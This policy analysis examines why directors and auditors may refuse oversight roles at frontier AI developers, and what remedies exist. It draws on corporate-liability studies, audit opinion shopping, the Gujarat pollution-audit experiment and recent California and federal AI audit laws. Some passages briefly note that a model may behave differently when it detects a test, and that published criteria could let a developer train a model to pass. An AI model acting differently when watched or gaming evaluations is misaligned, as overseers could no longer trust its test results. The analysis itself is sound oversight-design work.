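The most direct evidence that liability deters directors comes from India. Its Companies Act of 2013 made independent directors liable for a company's wrongdoing if they knew of it through the board and consented to it, or if they had not acted diligently. *Does Personal Liability Deter Individuals from Serving as Independent Directors?* (Naaraayanan and Nielsen, 2021) used this change as a natural experiment to test whether independent directors became less willing to serve on Indian boards, and whether the effect depended on the company.

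The study found that the law deterred people from serving, especially at companies that faced more litigation and regulatory risk and where directors had less money to gain. This pattern makes it more likely that liability was the cause, because a general loss of interest in board work would not obviously be concentrated at the riskiest companies.

Frontier developers face a lot of legal risk, so the finding is relevant to them. But an Indian director can be liable for a lack of diligence, whereas a Delaware director normally owes the company damages only for acting in bad faith. Indian company law also relies more on criminal penalties, which insurance cannot cover. The study is good evidence that directors respond to a real increase in personal liability, but it doesn't establish that Delaware's much milder rules deter anyone. The Accord did not change those rules.

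In November 2021, a court in Guangzhou, China, held five independent directors of Kangmei Pharmaceutical, which had falsified its accounts, jointly liable for 5% or 10% of investors' losses of about 2.46 billion yuan. Those held liable for 10% faced a maximum of about $38 million each, for a job that paid a small fraction of that. Over the following weeks, independent directors at more than 20 other listed companies resigned. Some would have left anyway, and many gave personal reasons, but the timing suggests that one frightening judgment can strongly affect directors it does not involve. A similar judgment against an AI developer's directors might have the same effect in the United States, even if its facts were unusual.

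American evidence suggests that companies can usually find directors if they pay more. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which followed the collapse of Enron and WorldCom, gave audit committees more work and responsibility, and stock exchanges then required most listed companies to have a majority of independent directors. *The Effects and Unintended Consequences of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act on the Supply and Demand for Directors* (Linck, Netter and Yang, 2009) follows more than 8,000 public companies through these changes.

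Board committees met more often after the act, and premiums for directors' insurance doubled. But boards became larger and more independent. Directors' pay rose, especially relative to sales at small companies, which paid $3.19 in directors' fees per $1,000 of sales in 2004, up from $2.35 in 2001. Companies appointed more lawyers, consultants, financial experts and retired executives, and fewer people who were still running other companies.

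Pay would rise if directors had become more reluctant to serve or if companies wanted more of them. Boards grew, so the extra demand must have outweighed any reluctance. The act applied to almost all listed companies at once, and the Enron and WorldCom scandals had also frightened directors, so the study cannot cleanly separate the act's effects from those of the scandals.

Frontier developers can afford higher fees much more easily than the small companies in the study could. They will find it harder to copy the other adjustment. After 2002, companies could recruit from a large supply of retired finance chiefs and former audit partners who already understood accounts, but there is no comparable supply of retired frontier safety researchers. The study is therefore better evidence that developers will fill their seats than that they will fill them with specialists.

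Nevada moved in the opposite direction in 2001, when it began to protect directors and officers from damages even for disloyalty, unless they had committed intentional misconduct, fraud or a knowing violation of the law. This protection applied unless a company's charter provided otherwise. Donelson and Yust (2014), in *Litigation Risk and Agency Costs*, found that companies incorporated in Nevada lost value after the change relative to companies incorporated elsewhere.

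If fear of lawsuits had been keeping much better directors away, the Nevada companies should have benefited from the new law. They lost value instead, which suggests that any improvement in recruitment was worth less than the discipline the threat of lawsuits had provided. But the researchers measured the companies' value, not how many candidates accepted or refused, so the law may have made recruitment easier without helping shareholders. Many Nevada companies were also small and attracted little attention from investors or analysts, while outsiders watch a frontier developer far more closely.

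Lawsuits can matter to directors even when someone else pays. *Accountability of Independent Directors* (Brochet and Srinivasan, 2014) examined securities class actions from 1996 to 2010 and found that shareholders named about 11% of the sued companies' independent directors as defendants, and were more likely to name audit committee members. The named directors received more votes against them and were more likely to leave the board than their colleagues. Members of a safety committee would be obvious defendants after an AI accident, so a candidate who cared about keeping other board seats might reasonably decline even with excellent insurance.

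### Records that would separate the explanations

Search firms probably hold the most useful information. For each seat, a firm could report how many people it considered, how many it ruled out because of conflicts, how many it approached, and when and why any of them withdrew. It could publish totals without naming anyone. Audit firms have comparable records on the engagements they decline.

The competing explanations lead to different expectations about what those records would contain.

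| Main reason seats are hard to fill | What the records would contain |
|---|---|
| Personal liability | More refusals when a share offering is near, and fewer when the company offers a separate Side A policy |
| An undefined task | Audit firms that refuse work under the Accord but bid for it once someone has written down the scope and criteria |
| Too little power | More refusals at Meta or SpaceX than for OpenAI's committee, with similar pay and insurance |
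| The wrong pay | More acceptances at higher fees, or when companies replace shares with cash |
| Too few independent experts | Few approaches and few refusals, because conflicts rule most specialists out beforehand |

The reasons people give for declining would not be enough to show why they decline, because "I don't have the time" is a polite answer to almost any offer. If someone declines a safety committee for lack of time and joins a bank's board three months later, time was probably not the real problem. Search firms could easily check this, because board appointments at listed companies are public. They could also compare how often candidates turn down AI developers and other companies of similar size, since some candidates turn down every kind of board.

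The Accord's deadlines offer an early chance to collect some of this information. After the deadline for hiring an external auditor, each signatory could disclose how many firms it invited to bid and how many declined. The board committees will be less informative if they consist of existing directors, because the signatories won't have had to recruit anyone.

Even complete records would cover only a few dozen seats and engagements, and the companies differ in many ways. Meta differs from OpenAI in having a controlling shareholder, but also in its products, lawsuits and reputation. A survey experiment could separate these factors better. Researchers would show experienced directors a hypothetical offer from an AI developer and randomly vary one term, such as whether the committee can halt a release. If 40% would accept without that power and 50% with it, the researchers would need about 385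 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level.

A large search firm has access to that many directors. Directors lose nothing by declining a hypothetical offer, though, so the firm should later compare their answers with what they did when a real company approached them.

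## What refusals do to the credibility of oversight

Outsiders rarely learn who turned down an oversight job, but they can sometimes read the work of whoever took it. A report that finds no serious problems is reassuring only if the auditor would probably have found one had it existed. Refusals can affect that likelihood by changing who does the audit and how hard they look.

### The value of a clean report

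Suppose 300 of 1,000 control systems are defective. A strong auditor flags 80% of the defective systems and a weak one flags 30%. Both wrongly flag 10% of the 700 sound systems. These rates are invented, since nobody has measured how often auditors of frontier developers miss a defect.

| | Strong auditor | Weak auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Defective systems flagged | 240 | 90 |
| Defective systems passed | 60 | 210 |
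| Sound systems passed | 630 | 630 |
| Chance of a defect after a clean report | 60 ÷ 690, or about 9% | 210 ÷ 840, or 25% |

Before any audit, the chance of a defect was 30%. A clean report from the strong auditor lowers it to less than 10%, while a clean report from the weak auditor hardly changes it.

Readers often can't tell whether an auditor is strong or weak. If strong and weak auditors each do half the work, a clean report from an unknown auditor leaves an 18% chance of a defect. If most strong auditors then decline the work and their share falls to a fifth, the chance rises to 22%. The strong auditors who remain are as careful as before, but readers trust their reports less because more reports now come from weak auditors. This gives a good firm another reason to refuse, since it would be risking its reputation on work that readers couldn't distinguish from a careless competitor's.

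### Four ways refusals could weaken oversight

It is plausible that refusals leave weaker overseers behind, but there is no direct evidence that this has happened at AI developers. Cautious experts may withdraw and leave the work to less careful people. A partner who understands how much a sample of 60 alerts can miss has more reason to worry about signing than one who has never done the calculation. But caution and skill do not always go together. A large accounting firm might refuse because it has a global business to protect, while a small evaluator with better technical staff accepts. Some experts also join because they are worried, as Paul Christiano did at OpenAI.

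Companies can also look for a lenient auditor. The best evidence on this comes from audits of financial controls. Auditors of larger listed US companies must give an opinion on whether the company's financial reporting controls work. They must give an adverse opinion if a "material weakness" remains at the end of the year, but not for a less serious "significant deficiency", and telling the two apart takes a lot of judgment.

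*Internal Control Opinion Shopping and Audit Market Competition* (Newton, Persellin and colleagues, 2016) used data from 2005 to 2011 to estimate each company's chance of an adverse opinion if it kept its auditor and if it replaced it. Companies tended to choose whichever option made a clean opinion more likely, mainly in cities where audit firms competed closely. Among companies that dismissed their auditors, this was more common when the dismissal came in the second half of the year, when managers could better guess what the auditor would conclude.

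A company can therefore shop without changing auditors, by keeping one it expects to be lenient. This is hard for outsiders to notice. Michael Wilkins, one of the researchers, made the same point in a statement from the American Accounting Association. Auditors may become more lenient in response, because an adverse opinion can raise their chance of dismissal, as *Do PCAOB Inspections Improve the Quality of Internal Control Audits?* points out.

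Newton and colleagues inferred shopping from a statistical model and did not observe anyone's motives, so a company might have replaced its auditor for a reason the model left out, such as a new finance chief who also repaired the controls. Still, the audits they studied resemble the safety audits that developers have promised, and shopping for a safety auditor would probably be easier because financial auditors have clearer standards and a regulator that inspects their work.

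In the invented example, a developer could hire the strong auditor first and replace it with the weak one whenever it flags a problem. If the two auditors' errors are independent, 228 of the 300 defective systems and 693 of the 700 sound ones would get a clean report. The chance of a defect after a clean report would then be about 25%, so hiring the strong auditor first would do almost nothing for the public.

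A developer that controls publication could, without dismissing anyone, hire three strong evaluators and publish only the clean reports. If the evaluators' errors were independent, a reader who saw a clean report and didn't know about the others would face a 17% chance of a defect, about twice what they would expect. An opinion column in Financial Express compares this kind of control to a drug company that funds a trial, selects the investigators and decides which findings to publish.

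When nobody will sign a broad conclusion, a developer can keep narrowing the audit's scope until somebody will. Suppose half of the defects lie in systems outside the narrower scope. The strong auditor still catches 80% of the defects it looks for, but that is now only 40% of all defects. If it still flags 10% of sound systems, the chance of a defect after a clean report rises from 9% to 22%. The scope can also shrink after work begins. Desai describes a developer that disputes an evaluator's finding of a serious cybersecurity flaw and presses for a narrower scope. An evaluator that the developer could easily replace might give in.

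Refusals may also leave a few overseers serving every developer. Suppose an evaluator has four clients that each pay $3 million a year, and spends $11 million a year on staff and equipment. Losing one client would turn its $1 million surplus into a $2 million deficit, so the evaluator might hesitate to publish a finding that could end a contract. An evaluator that takes no fees might similarly worry about losing access to the models.

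But scarcity also helps the evaluator. A developer that is legally required to have an audit cannot easily dismiss its auditor if every other qualified firm is fully booked. Newton and colleagues' results suggest that having fewer rival auditors makes it harder for companies to shop for a favorable opinion. The wider evidence is mixed, and *The existence and effect of competition in the audit market* cites other studies in which audits were worse where fewer firms shared the market. For AI, much would depend on whether the developer or the evaluator could more easily replace the other.

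A small group of overseers would also share blind spots. If one firm audits all six signatories of the White House Accord with a method that cannot detect a certain kind of monitoring failure, it will miss that failure at all six. Readers who treated the six clean reports as independent evidence would be too confident.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required many highly polluting plants to have an outside auditor measure their pollution every year. The plants chose and paid their auditors, as AI developers do. An honest audit at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000 rupees, but plants reported paying 24,000 on average, so many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

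Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state's pollution regulator to test a different system. They took 473 plants and randomly assigned about half of them to four changes, which ran for two years:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant could not choose another.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
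- Engineers from independent colleges measured the pollution again after a randomly chosen 20% of the auditors' readings, without announcing their visits.
- In the second year, auditors whose readings came closest to these re-checks earned more, up to 52,500 rupees, and the least accurate earned 35,000.

Late in the second year, the researchers also sent engineers to a sample of the plants still under the old system. For one pollutant, fine particles from boiler chimneys, auditors had reported that only 7% of these plants exceeded the legal limit, but the engineers found that 59% did. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings were just below the limit, low enough to show compliance but not so low as to look suspicious.

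Across all the pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limits. The new system reduced such false reports by about 80%. By a rough calculation from the study's figures, about a third of the readings reported as compliant under the old system were really over the limit, compared with about 8% under the new one. This assumes that auditors never reported a compliant plant as a violator.

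Pollution fell as well, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, but almost all of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the legal limits rose by less than three percentage points, which could easily be chance. This is probably because the regulator rarely closed plants or cut off their power for slightly exceeding a limit, but often took or threatened such measures against plants that exceeded a limit more than tenfold. Better audits changed what plants did when an honest report was likely to lead to severe penalties. The Accord itself imposes no legal penalty on a developer whose auditor reports a serious fault under it.

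The experiment is strong evidence about how incentives affect auditors, but not about which auditors take the work. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more honestly at the plants in the new one, though they knew how to measure pollution under both. A developer that recruits a highly respected audit firm might therefore still get a poor audit if it can dismiss the firm for finding problems. An ordinary firm might do good work under better terms if it knows how to do the tests, but that knowledge is harder to acquire for frontier models than for chimneys.

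Duflo and colleagues couldn't separate the effects of random assignment, central payment and re-checks because they introduced the changes together. But the pollution that auditors reported jumped when the accuracy payments began, which suggests the payments helped. The experiment lasted only two years, and the researchers warn that the engineers doing re-checks might eventually collude with auditors. Gujarat has since adopted random assignment, in a 2015 reform described in J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*.

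Re-checking is harder with AI because a model may behave differently when it detects a test. The mathematician Maurice Chiodo told Krywko that auditors need to sample a model "when it doesn't think that you're looking", which is close to what the engineers' unannounced visits achieved. Jacob Steinhardt of Transluce was less convinced by randomly sampling a model's ordinary conversations, because this method does not let auditors anticipate new problems.

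### Whether expert directors oversee better

If specialists decline board seats, the loss depends on how much difference they would have made. Hardly any research covers technical experts on safety committees, so the nearest evidence comes from other industries.

In *Subprime Crisis and Board (In-)Competence*, Hau and Thum (2009) studied the careers of 593 supervisory board members at Germany's 29 largest banks. (A German supervisory board oversees the managers but does not run the company.) They scored each board's experience in finance and management and compared the scores with the bank's losses in the financial crisis, measured as a share of its assets from early 2007 to the third quarter of 2008 (as explained in their VoxEU article). Banks whose boards knew more about finance lost less.

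This is a correlation among only 29 banks. State-owned banks had less experienced boards and larger losses, and state ownership might have caused both, for example if politicians chose the directors and also encouraged the bank to take risks. A later update by Hau, Radach and Thum, *Is Insufficient Supervisory Board Competence a Risk Factor for Banks?*, states that research in many countries has confirmed the link. But the link concerns directors' knowledge of banking, and the equivalent for a safety committee would be knowledge of how a model can defeat its monitoring.

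Drug companies may be a closer comparison. *Opening the black box* (Klarner, Probst and Useem, 2019) examined how the boards of four listed drug companies dealt with new products. Directors with deep expertise oversaw the science, and the full board then considered the strategy. This shows how a committee with one or two specialists could divide its work, but four case studies cannot establish that the specialists improved the companies' decisions.

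Companies have become keener to advertise their directors' expertise. Shapira and Nili (2024), in *Specialist Directors*, collected the documents that large and small US companies sent shareholders before their annual meetings in 2016, 2019 and 2022. The share with a chart of directors' skills rose from 14% to 66%, and companies added hundreds of directors with narrow expertise in subjects such as climate and cybersecurity. Boeing also agreed, as part of the 737 MAX settlement, to appoint a director with expertise in airplane safety and to keep at least three directors with experience in aviation, engineering or product safety oversight.

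Shapira and Nili warn that the other directors on a board may defer too much to an expert director, which they call "authority bias". They base this on interviews with directors who choose board candidates and on research into group decisions. On a safety committee of three, two members might stop asking questions because the third is a machine learning professor, and the committee would then catch only what the professor caught. Shapira and Nili also warn of "board washing", in which a company uses its directors' credentials to hide how it behaves. They did not measure whether expert directors improved oversight.

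An expert on a board can be ignored. A researcher who interviewed directors writes in Canadian Accountant that a director's credentials may not match how competent colleagues think the director is. Directors also tended to follow the chair and avoid challenging one another in order to stay on good terms. An AI safety researcher on a board of chief executives might notice that a test was badly designed but fail to convince anyone that the flaw mattered.

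### Reasons to worry less

Famous generalists may be better than specialists at getting a company to act. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a specialist would notice 80% of serious problems and persuade the board to act on 40% of those, while a well-known former chief executive would notice 30% and persuade the board to act on 90% of those. Working alone, the specialist would get 32% of serious problems dealt with and the generalist 27%. If the specialist briefed the generalist, who then took up every problem the specialist had noticed, together they could get 72% dealt with.

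A generalist is most useful when someone has already identified the problem and the chief executive is resisting. The members of Anthropic's safety and risk committee, neither of whom is an AI safety specialist, could stand up to the chief executive well if an evaluator told them plainly what was wrong, but they would probably not notice a problem the evaluator had missed. Refusals by specialists therefore do more harm when they affect both the committee and the outside evaluator.

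Even the weak auditor in the first example finds 90 defective systems that the company might otherwise have left unfixed. An annual audit also forces managers to gather evidence by a set date and leaves a written record of the findings.

These benefits depend on somebody using the records. Gujarat's regulator did very little with its audit reports for years, according to manufacturers quoted in a Harvard Kennedy School teaching case. The manufacturers went to court to end the scheme, but in 2010 the Gujarat High Court kept it and ordered the regulator to follow up, so that the data did not "collect dust". Even then, false readings would have been a poor basis for action. In Illinois the attorney general can act on an audit report, so even a weak report may lead to action. Under the Accord, the decision to act is mostly up to the company's own board.

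A weak audit can also do harm if people overrate it. Suppose a hospital will buy an AI system only if the chance of a defect is below 10%. Without an audit, it buys none of the 1,000 systems in the example, because each has a 30% chance of being defective. If it mistakes the weak auditor's clean reports for a strong auditor's, it will accept any of 840 systems, of which 210 (25%) are defective. The hospital would have been safer without the weak audit, though the company and its regulator may still learn something from it.

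A refusal may reflect caution rather than a fault in the company. An audit firm that declines because no suitable criteria exist would also decline a well-run developer. Mazars paused its proof-of-reserves work for all cryptocurrency companies, so its decision was weak evidence about any particular exchange.

Suppose 30% of developers have defective controls, and audit firms, after a brief look, turn down 60% of those developers and 50% of the rest. One refusal then raises the chance that a developer's controls are defective to only about 34%. Five refusals would raise it to about 52% if each firm judged independently, but would hardly change it if all five refused for the same reason, such as the lack of criteria. A firm that resigns after months inside the company knows much more about the controls, so its resignation should worry outsiders far more than a refusal at the start.

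## Ways to make the roles acceptable, and what each costs

An audit firm that refuses the role because no suitable criteria exist might accept once someone writes them. Firms and directors with other worries need other remedies, most of which require giving something up, such as the public's right to sue a careless auditor or the developer's freedom to choose its auditor.

### A safe harbour for the committee's expert

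A safety specialist may fear that a court would expect more of them than of the generalists on the same committee. Financial specialists had a similar worry about the rule on disclosing audit committees' financial experts, which comes from Section 407 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. Commenters on the draft rules warned that the "financial expert" label would put candidates off.

The SEC responded in 2003 with a safe harbour, a rule that protects a person who meets stated conditions. Under it, the label alone does not make someone an "expert" for Section 11 claims over a share offering, or give them greater duties or liability than the other members. The other members keep their full duties, so they cannot leave everything to the expert.

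A similar rule for safety committees would barely weaken protection for the public, because the specialist would still have the same duties as an ordinary member. But it might not reassure specialists much. In 2004 the Delaware Court of Chancery held a director of Emerging Communications personally liable for supporting a buyout at $10.25 a share, when the court valued the shares at $38.05. He was an investment adviser who knew the telecoms industry well, and the judge concluded that he must have had strong reason to think the price unfair. An AI researcher who reads about a monitoring failure will likewise understand it better than a retired banker would, whether or not the researcher is formally designated an expert. An SEC rule for listed companies also would not cover OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, which belongs to a private foundation.

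### Caps on auditors' liability

Until 2008, British law did not let a company and its financial auditor agree to limit the auditor's liability. The Companies Act 2006 now allows a cap for one financial year at a time if shareholders approve it. If the cap is lower than is fair and reasonable, a court can raise it.

Few listed companies seem to have used this power. Their shareholders would give up a possible claim for little in return, and the SEC's independence rules make such a cap impractical for a company also listed in the United States. Germany sets its caps by statute. When the payments company Wirecard collapsed in 2020, the auditor of a listed German company owed at most €4 million for a careless mistake. In 2021 Germany raised this cap to €16 million and removed the one for gross negligence, so lawmakers may raise or remove a cap after the first large scandal.

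A safety auditor's contract can already cap what the developer recovers from the auditor, so a statute would add protection only if it also limited claims by outsiders, such as patients injured after an AI agent breaks into a hospital's computer systems. Those outsiders would bear any loss above the cap unless someone else paid.

### Shared cover for a disaster

Before the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, private insurers would cover only a small part of the possible damage from a nuclear accident, and companies did not want to build reactors without more coverage. The act required operators to buy the $60 million of insurance then available, committed the government to pay up to $500 million more, and capped total liability at the sum of the two.

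The industry now provides almost all the cover for commercial reactors. Operators buy $500 million of insurance for each site. If an accident costs more than that, all operators contribute up to about $166 million for each of their reactors, bringing the total to roughly $16 billion. If that isn't enough, Congress decides whether to provide more.

The cover extends to the operator and to suppliers and contractors who may be liable. An AI version could therefore pay claims against directors and auditors even if the developer went bankrupt or its insurers had excluded AI. Victims would also be better off than under a simple cap, because they could claim from a fund.

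Matching the nuclear industry's total of $16 billion would be harder with so few companies. If the six signatories of the White House Accord shared it equally, each would have to promise about $2.7 billion. Careful developers would be paying for harm caused by careless ones, and taxpayers might have to pay for losses above that total. Such schemes are also hard to end. Congress meant Price-Anderson to last ten years, but in 2024 it extended the act to 2065.

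Sharing the cost gives companies a reason to watch one another. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, nuclear operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects plants with help from other operators' staff. The institute is probably the best precedent for Musk's idea of companies "grading each other's homework". But a federal regulator also inspects American reactors, and the institute keeps its plant reports confidential.

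### Whether protected overseers look less hard

California's legislators faced this objection in 2025, when the first version of Senate Bill 813 proposed that private organisations certify AI models. Certification would have given developers and the businesses using their models a defence against claims for injury and property damage, except in cases of intentional misconduct. It would not have protected the certifiers.

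The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) gives the example of a company that puts certified driving software in its cars, notices serious safety problems, and sends the cars out anyway. If a car then killed a pedestrian, the family could hold neither the company nor the software's developer liable. According to the analysis, businesses would also have a reason not to investigate a certified model, since anything they learned might later be evidence of intent, and certifiers competing for customers would be tempted to lower their standards.

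Limiting auditors' liability could have a similar effect. Suppose, using invented figures, that an audit firm would owe $500 million if it missed a fault, and that an extra month of testing would cost $400,000 and cut the chance of this from 0.3% to 0.1%. The testing would reduce the firm's expected liability by $1 million, which is more than it costs. If a law capped the firm's liability at $50 million, the reduction would be only $100,000, and a firm that cared only about money would skip the testing. The cap would have to be at least $200 million for the testing to pay for itself.

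The usual answer is to protect only those who can document that they did the work. If a firm that did the extra month of work owed nothing and a firm that skipped it faced the full $500 million, skipping it would cost $1.5 million on average, compared with $400,000 for doing it. Section 11 already does something similar for directors, excusing those who can prove they made a reasonable investigation.

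The weakness of this approach is that somebody has to list in advance what counts as enough work. Firms will do what is on the list and may do little else, and a list written for this year's models could soon protect firms that run obsolete tests. The approach is still better than a low cap because it gives auditors a reason to test. Auditors also need it more than directors do, since Delaware law already protects directors who respond honestly to a warning.

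Developers may not support any of these measures. In a letter quoted in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026), the California Chamber of Commerce and three technology trade groups wanted auditors to face "reputational and legal consequences" for misconduct and negligence.

### Criteria, access and publication

Publishing the criteria for an audit removes one reason for auditors to refuse the work, because an accounting firm could not base a public audit opinion on secret criteria. It does not excuse anyone from blame. The federal government has so far not published the criteria for its own reviews. In August 2026 the White House agreed with leading developers on a voluntary framework that lets officials examine a model for up to 30 days before release. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs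 aren’t happy*, reports that the administration does not plan to publish the framework. A person familiar with the briefing told her that it did not clearly define which models were "state-of-the-art" or what counted as a national security risk.

Publishing the criteria could let a developer train a model to pass the test. One solution is to publish what the auditor must establish, for example that monitoring catches most simulated attacks, but keep the specific attacks secret.

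Guaranteed access could also help make the roles acceptable. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection notes that the Illinois audit law entitles auditors to the materials they reasonably need. A policy framework that Anthropic released in June 2026 would go further by letting independent evaluators see the unredacted version of a developer's latest risk report, use the developer's most capable models, and publish almost anything except confidential information.

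More access means more people could leak a trade secret or a description of how to attack a model. Wider publication also increases the auditor's legal risk, so a law that guaranteed it might have to limit readers' legal claims against auditors to get large accounting firms to take part.

### Protection from dismissal

Caputo suggests protecting a developer's internal safety teams much as Congress protects independent agencies. Governors of the Federal Reserve, for example, serve staggered 14-year terms, the president can remove them only for cause, and the Fed funds itself from interest on securities. Under Caputo's proposal, the developer's board would ratify appointments to the safety teams, and their pay would come from money set aside in advance, even if the company stopped growing.

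This would help a safety committee, because the people who inform it would have less to fear from the chief executive. Caputo accepts that it would create friction and take resources away from products. It would also make an incompetent safety team harder to replace.

Delaware companies can already give their directors some security by dividing the board into classes that come up for election in different years. Shareholders can then normally remove a director during their term only for cause. At Meta or SpaceX, this would stop the controlling shareholder from dismissing a director mid-term over a disagreement, but he could still refuse to re-elect them.

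Publicity might be enough to protect auditors. When a listed US company changes its financial auditor, it must announce the change within four business days and disclose certain recent disagreements with the auditor. The departing auditor then writes a letter stating whether it agrees with the company's account. This rule does not cover safety auditors. Extending it to them would cost very little and would make it harder for a developer to quietly replace an auditor that had found a problem.

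### Pooled fees and assigned auditors

Anthropic's June framework proposed that governments fund evaluators, or arrange for several developers to pay into a pool, so that evaluators don't depend on any one developer. It also suggested funding new organisations that want to become evaluators, which might ease the shortage of experts after a few years.

A pool could also pay for the model use that developers now give METR free. According to The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026), METR used about $400,000 of credits from OpenAI to investigate the Hugging Face attack, and it ran a model from the same family as one involved in the attack. Even if a pool had paid for the credits, METR would still have relied on an OpenAI model to help investigate OpenAI.

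The United States already funds its audit regulator, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, through a fee on listed companies. Because the fee is compulsory and depends largely on market value, no company can punish the regulator by withholding money. A levy of 0.05% on Anthropic's revenue would have raised about $8 million in the first half of 2026. The main danger is that whoever controls the pooled money could deny an evaluator work at every developer at once.

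A third party can also choose the auditor. Random assignment was part of a package of reforms that sharply reduced false pollution reports in Gujarat. In England, a company called Public Sector Audit Appointments selects the auditors of nearly all local councils and sets their fees. Few firms wanted the work, and the firms were short of staff. Auditors finished only about 1% of the councils' 2022–23 audits on time, and fees under the next contracts rose by about 150%. Complicated accounts and tougher regulation also contributed to the delays, but an appointing body still cannot assign auditors who are unwilling to bid. A developer also could no longer pick a firm that knew its systems.

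### California's two laws

Two California bills on AI auditors became law on 9 September 2026. Assembly Bill 1405 governs who may carry out certain audits, and Senate Bill 813 lets the state recognise organisations with particular expertise. Neither requires developers to be audited.

From 1 January 2029, anyone who wants to offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" must first register with California's Government Operations Agency, according to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). A covered audit assesses the internal controls that an AI system needs to comply with state law. An auditor hired only to check a developer's promises under the Accord might not have to register.

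AB 1405 has fairly detailed independence rules:

- The auditor cannot have a financial, business or employment relationship that would reasonably be expected to impair its independence, though it may accept reasonable pay for the audit.
- It cannot examine anything that it materially designed, built or operated for the client.
- Nobody working on the audit may seek or accept a job with the client until their part in it is over. An earlier version of the bill would have made them wait another 12 months.
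- The auditor cannot assign someone who, in the past 12 months, worked for the client with material responsibility for the subject of the audit.

Industry specialists can still serve under these rules. A researcher who left OpenAI's monitoring team six months ago could not audit that monitoring, but could audit Anthropic's. The audit report must also describe any important gaps in the auditor's evidence or access, which should help the auditor avoid promising too much.

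Licensed accountants satisfy the independence rules if they follow their own profession's standards, including the one on suitable criteria. AB 1405 requires other auditors to follow recognised industry standards only "to the extent appropriate standards are available", so they could take on audits that an accounting firm would have to refuse.

SB 813 gives the same agency until 1 January 2028 to develop criteria for designating "independent verification organizations". The chaptered text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) allows companies, non-profits and universities to apply. The agency must consider whether an applicant has enough technical expertise and is free from control by the company it assesses. The applicant may charge market rates, but its pay cannot depend on what it finds. Once designated, it must report each year any changes in its funding that bear on its independence.

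Successive versions of the bill in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) replaced the original liability shield with a presumption that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care, which a claimant could rebut with evidence, and then dropped the presumption too. Under the signed law, an audit that followed a standard identified under the act is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a suit over harm caused by AI, so a developer can show the court a favourable audit but the injured person can still argue that the audit was poor.

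Neither law protects auditors from lawsuits, and AB 1405 requires them to keep the documents behind their results for at least ten years, which would help anyone suing them. A firm worried about liability therefore has little new reason to accept the role. The laws also give firms worried about scope only part of what they need. Amendments in August removed a planned commission and the state's duty to write safety standards, changes that the software trade group BSA welcomed. The agency must instead convene working groups, including engineers from competing AI companies, to help identify standards.

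### An industry standards body

In mid-September 2026, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were still only discussing a body that would test advanced models before release, Rubio-Licht reports, citing CNN. Demis Hassabis had proposed such a body in July, modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which regulates stockbrokers. The same month, Bloomberg reported that the Trump administration was considering a regulator of this type (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*).

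A standards body like FINRA could write the criteria that auditors lack, but FINRA's power comes from federal law. Most brokers that deal with the public have to join, and FINRA can fine or expel them under the SEC's supervision. Courts have generally protected it from private suits for damages over its regulatory work. A body that developers created by contract probably could not claim that immunity, and a member that disliked its findings might leave. Antitrust law could also be a problem if competitors agreed to delay one another's products.

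Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Rubio-Licht that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior" without other tools, including a duty for companies to fix the problems testers find. A body run by the developers would have to impose that duty on the companies that fund it.

### The FRONTIER Act

The federal FRONTIER Act would make such outside review a legal duty. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it in July 2026 with four colleagues, and OpenAI supports it. *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, from the opinion newsletter amuse on X, describes the bill as requiring annual independent audits of large developers. Those with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI development spending over three years would also need continuing assessment by an organisation licensed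 by the Commerce Department.

The licensed organisation would judge whether the developer's safety framework, if followed, would keep catastrophic risk acceptably low. This is much harder than judging whether the developer complied with its framework, and an assessor who got it wrong would bear more responsibility for the mistake. The June draft on which the bill builds gave licensed verifiers a liability shield, according to IAPP's *A view from DC*. Any firm considering applying for a licence would want to know whether the final law included such a shield.

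Fathom (2026), a non-profit that sponsored SB 813, supports competition between verifiers whose licences the government can revoke. It is an interested party, since it told California legislators in 2025 that it was qualified to certify models itself. Competition would bring in more verifiers, but they might compete by being lenient, as the California Senate Judiciary Committee warned. Losing a licence that earns a firm $1 million a year is also a weak deterrent when a fault the firm misses could do $1 billion of damage.

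If few firms obtained licences, developers might have to wait months for an assessment. According to the newsletter, the bill would have the Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, review the supply of assessors and the barriers to entry every year. These reviews would reveal a shortage but would not train more assessors.

The bill would also replace the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois, according to Trahan's office (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). An audit firm would then have one set of rules to learn, but the Illinois audits might never happen.

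In mid-September the bill was still waiting in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and thought the bill might be part of a package ready for a vote in December. If it does not pass before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it will lapse and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Democrats won both chambers in November, but *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) found it unclear what form their work on AI would take.

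### Remedies, problems and costs

| Remedy | Problem it addresses | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Safe harbour for the committee's expert | Liability | Little lost accountability, but little protection for what the expert actually knew |
| Cap on auditors' liability | Liability | Victims may bear the rest of the loss, and auditors have less reason to test |
| Shared or state-backed cover | Liability | Careful developers, and perhaps taxpayers, pay for others' accidents |
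| Protection for documented diligence | Liability | Auditors may do only the work on the list |
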